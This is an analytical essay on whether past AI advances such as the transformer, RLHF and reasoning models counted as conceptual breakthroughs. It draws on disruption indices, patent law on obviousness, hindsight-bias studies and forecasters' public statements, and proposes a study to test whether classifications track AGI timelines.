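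The disruption index agrees with some expert opinion. According to *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025), papers that scholars had nominated as disruptive scored 0.21 on average, which put them in the top 1%, while those nominated as extensions of earlier work scored −0.011. But the scholars already knew what had become of these papers. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested such indices, including on whether they identify disruptive papers better than citation counts do, and found substantial limitations in several widely studied ones.

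The results for language models are confusing. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) ranks the transformer paper as the third most disruptive in AI, but *Citations Are Late* (2026) could not find a clean citation record for it in OpenAlex, a large public database. The latter analysis also classes BERT, an influential Google language model from 2018, as consolidating earlier work, whereas the labelling instructions in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) use BERT as a prime example of disruption.

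*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) gives a case in which the formula gets the intellectual history backwards. The transformer paper cites both the paper by Bahdanau and colleagues that introduced attention and an earlier paper they had cited, on the LSTM. This counts as evidence that attention was not disruptive. The transformer paper does not cite the LSTM paper's own predecessors, so it counts as evidence that the LSTM was disruptive, even though the transformer was designed to do without the recurrence that the LSTM relies on.

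Even a perfect disruption index would come too late for forecasters, because it needs years of citations. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) found that a paper's classification after ten years matched its final one more than 80% of the time, but that classifications after three years were unstable. By that standard, the transformer paper, published in 2017, could not be reliably classified until 2027.

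Some citation measures of novelty can be calculated on the day a paper is published, because they depend only on whether its references are an unusual combination. These measures can be badly wrong. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that one of them rates Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which founded the theory of computation, as conventional, even though the paper has a very high disruption score of 0.71.

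### What patent courts learned

Patent courts have been separating invention from skilled improvement for much longer than AI forecasters have. They require an invention to be more than new. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the US Supreme Court considered a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood. The material and the way of fastening the knob were already known. The court held that the change took no more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic in the trade possessed, so it was "the work of the skillful mechanic, not that of the inventor".

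For a while the court seemed to require something like insight. In *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices*, a 1941 case about a cigarette lighter for cars, it wrote that a patentable device must reveal "the flash of creative genius". Congress dropped this requirement in the Patent Act of 1952. Since then an invention must not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and it does not matter whether the inventor arrived at it through years of trial and error or sudden inspiration. The law therefore no longer relies on Armstrong and colleagues' distinction between grind and insight, at least as a description of how the inventor worked.

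*Graham v. John Deere* (1966) set out how to apply the new rule:

1. Establish what the prior art contained, meaning everything relevant that was already public.
2. Identify the differences between the prior art and the invention.
3. Determine the level of ordinary skill in the field.
4. Decide whether the invention would have been obvious to somebody with that skill.

Courts deciding whether an invention was obvious may also consider its commercial success, a long-felt need for it and other people's failures. This evidence can correct for hindsight, but some of it brings success and importance back into a test of novelty. In *United States v. Adams*, the court upheld a patent on a battery whose components were all known, because experts had doubted that it could work and it performed far better than expected. So a combination of familiar parts can be a real invention if people had good reason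 not to expect much from it. Under that rule, someone who dismisses AlphaGo because it only combined known methods would first have to show that its strength was predictable.

Lower courts had often ruled that a combination of earlier inventions was obvious only if there was some specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about a car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court warned against applying such tests too rigidly. It said that a person of ordinary skill is also "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". If there is a need to solve a problem and only a limited number of identified, predictable solutions, trying them may well be obvious. Wiggins's mathematics leads to a similar conclusion, that what matters is the size of the search and whether anything guides it.

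The European Patent Office uses a more formal procedure, the problem-solution approach. The examiner finds the closest prior art, identifies the technical effect of the invention's new features, and defines the problem as how to achieve that effect. The problem statement must not hint at the solution. The examiner then asks whether a skilled person would have arrived at the invention, not just whether they could have.

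Residual connections show how a patent examiner might judge whether an idea was obvious. The closest prior art in December 2015 was the highway network, even if He and colleagues worked independently of it. The new feature was a shortcut without gates, which let extremely deep networks reach better accuracy. Anybody could have removed the gates, but the inventors of highway networks had preferred to keep them, which suggests that others would not have removed them. However, the only choice was between a gate and no gate, and having so few options favours the view that removing the gates was obvious. Two examiners could disagree about the answer, but they would be judging the same step.

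Google first filed for a US patent on the transformer in May 2017 and obtained it in October 2019. The patent is weak evidence that the transformer was a conceptual breakthrough. The examiner must have concluded that the claimed arrangement was not obvious, which fits the view that the transformer was more than a collection of existing parts. But the US office grants more than 300,000 patents a year, and an examiner has to grant one unless there is a reason to refuse it. By 2019 the examiner could also have known how successful the transformer had become.

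### Measuring hindsight

Hindsight bias affects nearly every judgement about past advances. It is the tendency to find an outcome more predictable, or an idea more obvious, once one knows about it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it by having people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate how likely each possible ending had been. Only some were told how the war had ended. They rated the actual ending as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, and the difference between the two groups is the size of the bias.

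The law professor Gregory Mandel applied this design to patents in 2006. Mock jurors read about a problem and the prior art. In one scenario, an inventor wanted a better way to teach people to throw different baseball pitches. Some jurors also learned the solution, a ball with marks that show where to put the fingers. Of the jurors who were not told the solution, 24% thought one would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who were told. In a second scenario, about a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 59%. Warning jurors about hindsight made little difference, and in a follow-up study Mandel found that applying the steps from *Graham* did not remove the bias either.

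Some of the gap may be reasonable, because seeing the solution reveals that the problem had a simple one. But the legal standard is based on someone who hasn't seen the solution. The jurors were not experts, and the inventions were simple enough for anyone to understand. An AI researcher judging the transformer might be less prone to hindsight bias because of their expertise, or more prone because they have used transformers every day for years.

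If the effect is even half as large for AI, it greatly affects how people classify past advances. Hindsight can also bias the classification in either direction. Knowing the solution makes an idea look obvious and therefore like engineering, while knowing how influential it became makes it look like a breakthrough. The first bias may affect Sholto Douglas's belief that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and the second may affect most popular histories of AI.

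### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether an idea was a breakthrough needs a date, a stated body of prior knowledge and a judge who does not know the outcome. Most of the existing evidence lacks at least one of these:

| | Quality judged | Date before the outcome | Stated prior knowledge | Judge ignorant of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wen and colleagues' experts** | Success | Yes | No | Yes |
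| **Impact marks at NeurIPS 2014** | Importance | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Disruption index** | Replacement of earlier work | No | Only the reference list | No |
| **Patent examination** | Novelty | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Mandel's jurors who did not know the solution** | Novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human experts probably can no longer take such a test on the transformer, because every competent judge knows it succeeded. An AI model trained only on text from before June 2017 could take it instead, much as Wen and colleagues tested their system on papers published after its training data ended. The model would need to judge research of that period well, which the experimenters could check on less famous papers. The other option is to collect experts' judgements of new ideas now and wait to see how the ideas turn out. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with 24 human experts, tests the related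 skill of designing and interpreting experiments.

The test should include many ideas that failed or that nobody took up, because a judge who sees only famous advances can score perfectly by calling everything a breakthrough. The experimenters also have to decide whether to show the judge an idea's first results, since conference reviewers see them but funders often don't.

Stating the prior knowledge may be the hardest part, because what people in a field knew can differ greatly from what was public. Patent law assumes that the skilled person has access to all the relevant prior art. Someone judging Pearl's 1982 algorithm by that standard would have to consider Gallager's 1962 paper and might well find the algorithm obvious, while someone considering only what AI researchers were reading at the time would probably find it new.

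## Whether forecasters classify the same advances to fit their timelines

Many people who classify past AI advances have also published forecasts that the classifications could support or undermine. Their statements of known date only sometimes fit the pattern expected from bias, in which forecasters with short timelines call past advances engineering and those with long timelines call them breakthroughs. Even when the statements do fit, bias is not the only possible explanation.

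### The transformer as a clean break

In 2021 Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 RLHF paper, debated online how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive. He expected it to arrive fairly gradually and gave a fast arrival about a 30% chance. He rejected the step from the LSTM to the transformer as an example of a sudden jump, "because the quantitative effect size isn't that big".

Gwern, a writer who had argued since 2020 that larger language models would keep getting more capable, called the transformer "a pretty clean break". Gwern said LSTMs had hardly ever exceeded 100 million parameters because they made poor use of extra compute beyond that size. Without the transformer, Gwern thought, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 and watched it fail, and the field would have carried on with small models. Gwern claimed that one can observe this alternative history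 "by simply looking", since nobody had come up with a recurrent network that scaled.

Christiano answered that the alternative history depends on what other research people would have done. Many systems already combined attention with LSTMs when the transformer appeared, so he asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where attention never caught on, or one where everybody used it but nobody thought of self-attention. He still called transformers "a big deal".

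They were looking at the same graph of LSTMs and transformers. Christiano said he would have counted an advance as sudden if existing methods had stalled at about 10²⁵ operations when researchers could already use 10³⁰, and if the new method had been more than ten times as efficient. He thought the transformer did not meet these conditions because LSTMs had stalled at about the scale people were using.

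Beck and colleagues' later results with xLSTM, a recurrent network that scales well, seem to favour Christiano. But Gwern had already noticed that researchers in 2021 were inventing networks without attention by starting from a transformer and asking how much of it they could remove. If Beck and colleagues also learned from transformers, their success doesn't show what would have happened without transformers.

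Christiano's and Gwern's classifications suit their arguments about how suddenly AI will arrive, since one clean break makes another easier to believe in. But they don't fit the suspicion that forecasters classify advances to suit their timelines. Christiano did not think the arguments of 2021 justified even a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, yet he was the one playing down the transformer. His forecast has since changed greatly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano now sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Asking Christiano about the transformer again would help show whether his view of the same history has changed with his forecast.

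People had the same argument in another online discussion in 2025, and this time their positions fit their timelines, as the suspicion would predict. A participant who expected AGI in the 2030s, after at least one more breakthrough, argued that technology advances in separate jumps, since nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. Someone with shorter timelines replied that a graph of the best language models over time shows no jump when transformers arrive, and at most a change of slope. They also thought that most progress resembles a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 innovations had cut the training time by a factor of 15.

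### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of the best-known arguments for short timelines, calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He based this on three trends. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were worth about another half. Together they multiply to a factor of ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. The third trend was "unhobbling", or removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His examples include RLHF, chain of thought (having the model write out its reasoning) and tool use, and he described them as simple improvements.

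The word "unhobbling" implies that the ability is already in the model, so nobody has to discover how to create it. This describes RLHF reasonably well, since RLHF mostly brought out what GPT-3 had learned from text. It describes chain of thought less well, because writing out the steps probably lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

The label also affects the forecast, because a reader who considers each unhobbling a discovery has less reason to expect the next one on schedule. Compute and algorithmic efficiency can be measured on the same numerical scale, but Aschenbrenner described unhobbling by its result, a change from chatbot to agent. Models now work as agents, so this part of the forecast has held up well. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a summary of the essay, repeats its estimates but explains "unhobbling" as a term for "paradigm-shifting developments" such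 as RLHF. It apparently treats this description as compatible with Aschenbrenner's.

Scott Alexander is an exception to the suspected pattern. In Astral Codex Ten, he counts RLHF and chain of thought as landmark discoveries, yet thinks AGI could come in the late 2020s or early 2030s even if it takes a new paradigm. These views are compatible because he doesn't think discoveries are very slow. He expects AI companies to adopt a new paradigm quickly, and to have several proposals ready if language models stop improving. He thinks developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the chips for that now exist.

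### Reasoning models and coding agents

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. François Chollet had designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. He called this "a genuine breakthrough", wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 there, and concluded that further progress "is about new ideas".

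OpenAI's Nat McAleese described the same model, o3, as still "just" a large language model, trained with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, McAleese attributed o3's advantage over o1 to more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers from an OpenAI graph that o3's reinforcement learning used ten times as much compute as o1's.

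Chollet and McAleese could both be right, since Chollet compared o3 with GPT-4 and McAleese compared it with o1. Between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI changed how it trained models to reason. Between o1 and o3, it mostly did more of the same training. How people classified AlphaGo also depended on what they compared it with.

Chollet's account of how o3 worked is more open to suspicion. He guessed that the model searched many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them, and he called this a form of program search. He had previously named program search guided by deep learning as the best path to AGI, and he had long argued that language models alone would not get there. His guess therefore made a language model's success count as support for his own theory. One online commenter who had found his earlier arguments convincing complained that Chollet never admitted being wrong and instead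 portrayed o3 as fundamentally different from its predecessors.

The complaint is partly fair, because Chollet acknowledged he could only speculate about the mechanism. But he also volunteered points that did not help his case. He noted that o3 wrote its "programs" in ordinary language instead of runnable code, and that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public practice puzzles. He also wrote that this line of work had been "a long time coming", which makes the breakthrough sound less sudden.

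Gary Marcus's 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* gives yet another classification of o3, as neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in ordinary programs. In 2026, he made the same claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. Leaked source code had revealed a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, written as conventional if-then logic. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling, and called this a massive vindication of what he had argued for 25 years.

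The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary programming, but not how much that programming contributes. To find out, somebody could run an older language model inside the same program, and the newer model inside a much simpler one. If the older model did nearly as well as the newer one, Marcus's explanation would look strong. Marcus also defines symbolic AI very broadly, counting any model that runs code as using it. A reader of the essay pointed out that even GPT-3 came with filters that searched its output for forbidden strings. If such filters count as symbolic AI, almost every AI product since then supports Marcus's explanation.

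Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has an equally flexible theory on the other side. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, in which seven things matter, including compute, the amount and quality of data, and an objective that keeps working as training grows. He said clever new methods don't matter very much. He described reinforcement learning as "just the same" as pretraining, because performance on mathematics contests and many other tasks rises steadily with the amount of training.

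The steady rise is evidence that companies can get more from reinforcement learning by spending more. But somebody had to find an objective that scales, and under Amodei's list, any such objective counts as confirmation once it works. A method that succeeded with little compute would count against Amodei's view, while Marcus's would be weakened by a purely neural system that needed no outside program. When a large model does well with some ordinary code around it, neither has to change his view much.

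Optimism about language models does not explain their disagreement either, because two critics of language models can disagree about what a successful hybrid shows. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, shares Marcus's doubt that language models learn in the right way. Yet he told Nature, in an article that Scientific American republished, that adding hand-crafted symbolic elements "is probably a mistake".

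### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience, as people do when they get better at a new job over their first months. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so what it learns on the job has to fit into the text it can read at one time or into notes it rereads later. Between 2025 and 2026, continual learning became the most discussed candidate for a missing idea in AI.

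In June 2025 Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" and cited it as a reason AGI was not imminent. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that some forecasters were being inconsistent. Companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if a model that learns like a person were close, there would be little point in training these skills in advance.

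Amodei replied in the February interview that the environments are meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill. GPT-2 had started to generalise once OpenAI trained it on a broad sample of the internet, and he expected the same from broad reinforcement learning. He admitted that it is a "genuine puzzle" why models need trillions of words when people do not, but guessed that this probably doesn't matter, since a trained model adapts well to what it reads in a long context. That same month he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary, but added that nobody knows yet.

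Despite his short timelines, Kokotajlo conceded in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that continual learning and data efficiency were two especially plausible limitations, and he would not have been surprised if the field had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. However, he was not sure that automating AI research requires either. Models could keep large collections of files, companies could update the weights regularly, and lessons from many deployed copies could make up for slow learning by each one.

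Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more pessimistic about current methods. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, possibly including continual learning.

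| | Forecast at the time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Patel, June 2025** | AGI not right around the corner | Continual learning, a huge bottleneck |
| **Karpathy, October 2025** | AGI a decade away | Solutions to difficult but "tractable" problems |
| **Sutskever, November 2025** | 5–20 years to a system that learns like a person | Something fundamental about generalising |
| **Kokotajlo, December 2025** | Median of 2031 for a superhuman AI researcher | Perhaps continual learning, but it may not be needed first |
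| **Hassabis, January 2026** | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs |
| **Amodei, February 2026** | 90% within ten years, probably much sooner | Probably nothing essential |
| **Patel, November 2026** | Superintelligence by 2030 | Basic learning abilities |

Amodei and Sutskever fit well with the suspicion that forecasters classify advances to suit their timelines. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, does not, since he expected problems he considered tractable to take a long time to solve. Hassabis does not either, since he expected AGI fairly soon even though he thought it might take breakthroughs.

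Patel's two entries are the most informative because they come from one person whose forecast changed by years. In his November 2026 response to critics, Patel still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work, but his expectations of AI research had changed. He now thinks automated researchers will make so much progress in one year that expert-level AI in every field will follow by 2030. If the new forecast had distorted his classification, he would probably have started calling continual learning a detail.

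These forecasters were also answering slightly different questions. Amodei was asked whether continual learning is necessary at all, Patel wrote about doing ordinary jobs, and Kokotajlo was mainly thinking about AI research. An AI that cannot learn a job over six months might still find a way to build one that can.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have disagreed about whether AI proofs contain new ideas or combine known techniques. In September 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt was impressed by an AI solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. He also thought that models were good at calculating, combining techniques and searching, but still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*). Terence Tao's interview with Patel has a chapter titled "AI makes papers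 richer and broader, but not deeper".

Litt made his remarks a month before the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication, so his description may not fit the later proofs. His point about choosing questions still holds, because people had posed the matrix multiplication question.

Patel thinks automated AI research rarely needs deep new theory, so he can be optimistic about it even if Litt is right about the proofs. The two could agree completely about the proofs and still disagree about what they imply for that research.

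This disagreement may also take a long time to settle. A chapter of Patel's June 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson is titled "The verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long". In that time, forecasters on either side could keep their preferred classification of the proofs without encountering decisive evidence.

### Three explanations

Bias towards one's own forecast would explain why Amodei sees continuity and Sutskever sees a fundamental gap. It does not explain the views of Alexander, Hassabis and Karpathy well, and it would have led Patel to change his description of the gap when he changed his forecast, which he did not do. These people are well known and discuss their views in public, so they are not a random sample that could be used to estimate how common the bias is.

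Different definitions explain more of the disputes than forecasters' timelines do. Gwern and Christiano disagreed mostly about a counterfactual, and Chollet and McAleese used different baselines. Marcus and Amodei each have a theory so broad that the same system can satisfy both. Wording also has a large effect on the answers of people with no public position to defend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 when asked about machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 when asked about automating every occupation.

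The classification may also come first and determine the forecast. Somebody who honestly concludes that language models lack an essential idea ought to expect a longer wait. One commenter on an essay by Byrnes lacked confidence in language models and so saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, which the commenter found a relief. Another disagreed, arguing that many more people can now experiment because a training run with roughly the computation of a human lifetime costs only about $200,000. Classifications and forecasts would correlate even if everyone were honest, so a correlation does not show bias.

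Labels for past advances have a less obvious effect than labels for future ones. Calling many past advances breakthroughs makes breakthroughs look frequent, which supports a short timeline if AGI needs only one more. Suppose a forecaster considers three advances from a seven-year period and three problems that remain. A strict standard counts one of each as needing a breakthrough, and a loose standard counts all three. If breakthroughs arrive one after another at the past rate, the expected wait is:

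| | Strict about what remains | Loose about what remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict about the past** | 7 years | 21 years |
| **Loose about the past** | 2.3 years | 7 years |

A forecaster who applies either standard consistently gets seven years. Using one standard for past advances and the other for remaining problems gives two possible forecasts, which differ by a factor of nine. It would therefore be suspicious if a forecaster called every past advance ordinary engineering and every remaining problem a breakthrough, or the reverse. Aschenbrenner's description of RLHF as simple is not suspicious by itself, and neither is Alexander's description of it as a landmark.

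### How experts defend failed predictions

The best evidence on how experts respond when their forecasts fail comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, though it concerns politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In related studies, he went back to experts after the forecast date had passed. Those whose predictions had succeeded usually took this as support for their theories, but those whose predictions had failed kept most of their confidence. Some blamed an unforeseeable shock, or argued that the conditions attached to the prediction had never applied. Others argued that the predicted outcome would still happen later, or that it had almost happened. For example, someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

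Tetlock also found that experts applied double standards to evidence. When he described supposed discoveries from the Soviet archives, experts were more critical of the research methods if the findings contradicted their own views. This is closer to the problem of classifying AI advances, because the experts' ratings of the methods should not have depended on which side the findings helped.

When a reasoning model does something that critics predicted language models could not do, the critics can reply that they meant *pure* language models, a defence that resembles one on Tetlock's list. Chollet and Marcus both said something like this. Forecasters with short timelines can say that they were right about everything except the date. Tetlock recognised that such defences are sometimes true, and Chollet's may be, since OpenAI had changed its training method. They are suspicious because people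 use them much more often after a failed prediction than after a successful one. A fair judge would ask whether, if o3 had scored low, Chollet would have discounted the result because o3 was not a pure language model.

In at least one case, forecasters with short timelines did not defend themselves in this way. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues pushed back their forecast for automated coding in December 2025, they attributed most of the change to better modelling and reported that their previous model had a bug and a mistaken assumption about diminishing returns.

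### The charges from each side

In 2025 Byrnes accused most people who work on AI safety of a subtler inconsistency. If asked directly, they agree that AI methods could change in important ways, but when asked anything else about the future of AI, "they'll answer as if they expect no such change". Byrnes does not expect language models ever to found and run a billion-dollar company unaided. He expects a different, brain-like kind of AI, which he thinks people could train with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

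One researcher answered the charge by estimating about a 65% chance that language models will be the main route to AGI if it arrives before 2035, which leaves 35% for something else. The researcher also gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. So at least one target of the charge had thought about new paradigms, though we can't tell from these estimates whether the rest of the researcher's forecasts took that 35% into account.

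Comparing a forecaster's conditional and overall probabilities is a simple way to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI needs a new paradigm, an 80% chance of AGI by 2032 if it doesn't need one, and a 20% chance if it does. The overall chance should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. A forecaster who gives these answers on one day and 75% for AGI by 2032 on another is neglecting the possible need for a new paradigm in the way Byrnes describes.

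Kokotajlo makes the opposite charge. He was "very unimpressed" by talk of the current paradigm's limits, since the last ten years had been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". The events of 2026 make his charge more persuasive. In early 2025, the participant who expected AGI in the 2030s described nearly all improvement since GPT-3.5 as superficial, which is very hard to reconcile with the proofs that followed.

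But Kokotajlo's record can't settle the matter without a list of limitations written in advance, because people remember the ones that were overcome. He himself says that continual learning and data efficiency remain limitations. The history also doesn't show that the others were overcome without new ideas. If reasoning models were a conceptual breakthrough, some critics correctly said that language models needed one but misjudged how long it would take.

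### A direct test

Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters classify advances to fit their timelines. Tetlock studied how experts defend predictions, and other researchers have measured how well people predict the success of ideas, but neither kind of study compares classifications with timelines. A direct test would not be especially difficult:

1. **Choose the advances.** Researchers collect 40 new AI methods whose larger effects are still unknown, and describe each one and its closest predecessors without naming the inventors. They also describe ten unsolved problems.
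2. **Record the judgements.** Forecasters say how likely each method and each solution is to count as a conceptual breakthrough. They give their timelines in a separate session some weeks away, so that they are less likely to make the answers match.
3. **Vary the definition.** Half the forecasters, chosen at random, use their own idea of a breakthrough, and the other half receive a written definition with a stated baseline.
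4. **Add independent raters.** People who have published no forecast classify the same methods. They also rate the forecasters' written reasons without seeing who wrote them or what timeline that person gave.
5. **Return later.** Once the results are in, the forecasters classify the methods again, and the researchers compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

If written definitions resolve most of the disagreement, ambiguity was the main cause. If forecasters with short and long timelines still differ, comparing them with the independent raters, who have nothing to defend, can show which group's classifications are further from the raters'. Including the unsolved problems would show whether anyone applies different standards to past and future advances. The return visit tests whether forecasters change their account of a prediction after it fails, as Tetlock found.

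This still would not separate bias from honest inference, because a forecaster's view of what is missing should affect the timeline. To separate them, the researchers would have to change either the timeline or the classification and see whether the other changes too. They could show some forecasters new evidence about chip supply or investment, which should change a timeline but does not bear on whether an old idea was original. If those forecasters then reclassified past advances, their timelines would be influencing their classifications. Other forecasters could learn of a forgotten predecessor to an advance, as Byrnes did with Gallager's work on belief propagation. It would be reasonable for them to change their classification and then their timeline.

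The study would need only about 45 forecasters on each side, each classifying 40 methods, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups at the 5% significance level. This assumes that the share of methods people call breakthroughs varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Recruitment is the harder problem, because the best-known forecasters have already explained in public how they classify the best-known advances. The study would have to rely on less famous people and on methods that nobody has argued about yet.

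## Forecasting without drawing the line

Forecasters can try to avoid sorting advances into engineering and breakthroughs. They can estimate how long a large advance takes to arrive, extend a trend that already contains past breakthroughs, or measure the skills that AI research needs. People used all three methods in 2026, but none fully avoids the question of whether ideas are missing.

### Waiting for the next large advance

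Scott Alexander wanted an answer for people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten, he estimated the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random point in the gap between two advances. If the last advance came *t* years ago, the next one comes within *s* years only if at least *t*/(*t* + *s*) of the gap has already passed. Since every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of this is

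1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. That gives even odds of another advance of the same size within nine years, and a chance of 3/(9 + 3) = 25% within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. This is why he thinks AGI could come soon even if it takes a new paradigm.

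The answer depends heavily on which past advance is the right size. These are the results for other landmarks on his list:

| Last advance of the right size | Years ago | Chance of another within three years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models, 2024** | 2 | 60% | 2028 |
| **RLHF and chatbots, 2022** | 4 | 43% | 2030 |
| **Transformer, 2017** | 9 | 25% | 2035 |
| **Modern deep learning, 2010** | 16 | 16% | 2042 |
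| **Networks with several layers, 1967** | 59 | 5% | 2085 |

So forecasters still have to classify advances, but now by size. Anyone who thinks reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer should restart the count in 2024, which raises the three-year chance from 25% to 60%.

The formula also uses only the time since the last landmark and ignores every earlier gap. Someone applying it in 1975, eight years after the 1967 landmark, would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1983, but the next one on the list came in 2010. The later gaps are seven, five and two years. The field may be speeding up, or people may count smaller advances when they remember them better. Alexander argues that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the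 wait.

Assuming a constant rate would be equally simple. If such advances arrive at random, one every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within three years is 28%. This is close to Alexander's figure, so the choice between a constant rate and Lindy's law hardly matters for short forecasts. Over 27 years, a constant rate gives 95% and Lindy's law gives 75%, because under Lindy's law a long gap without an advance is a sign that the gap will continue.

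Whether one advance would be enough matters much more. In Tsvi's calculation with random arrivals, the chances fall quickly when AGI needs several ideas. Lindy's law doesn't work for a series of advances, because *t* is zero immediately after each one and the formula then gives a 100% chance of another within any period, however short. An advance as important as the transformer may also not provide what AGI needs. For example, it could make models far cheaper to train but leave them unable to learn a job from experience.

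Alexander also thinks that leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms as long as larger language models keep improving, which is hard to reconcile with his calculation. If so, the time since 2017 partly reflects how little reason companies had to look for a replacement, so it is a poor guide to how long a serious search would take.

### Extending the trend

Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from extrapolating the progress of language models, even if they never become AGI themselves. In his account, new paradigms have let progress continue when older methods stopped turning extra compute into better results efficiently. The next paradigm would most likely start where language models stop and continue at about the same rate. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate the trend without knowing which paradigm will continue it.

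Computer chips are an encouraging precedent for forecasting by extending trends. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader pointed out that researchers demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986. Manufacturers now use the technology to print the smallest features on chips. Very few people forecasting computing power in 1990 could have predicted how it would develop, but they could extend the trend without predicting this. Another reader cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which steady exponential improvement over time fitted the data almost as well as a rule based on how much manufacturers had produced.

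The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative extrapolations have a better record than intuition alone. Its examples are forecasts of AGI based on when computers would match the number of operations in a human brain. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used this method to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which looks impressive now. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The record is therefore mixed, and people are more likely to remember the extrapolations that now look accurate.

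A more recent forecast did not depend on whether the improvements were engineering. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be about six months earlier.

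Such a line may stay straight because innovation comes mostly in many small steps, as the economist Robin Hanson has long argued, including in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. Many small steps make the total predictable. Suppose improvements arrive at random and are all worth the same. If a decade averages 100 small improvements, the total typically varies by about 10%, compared with about 50% if it averages four large ones.

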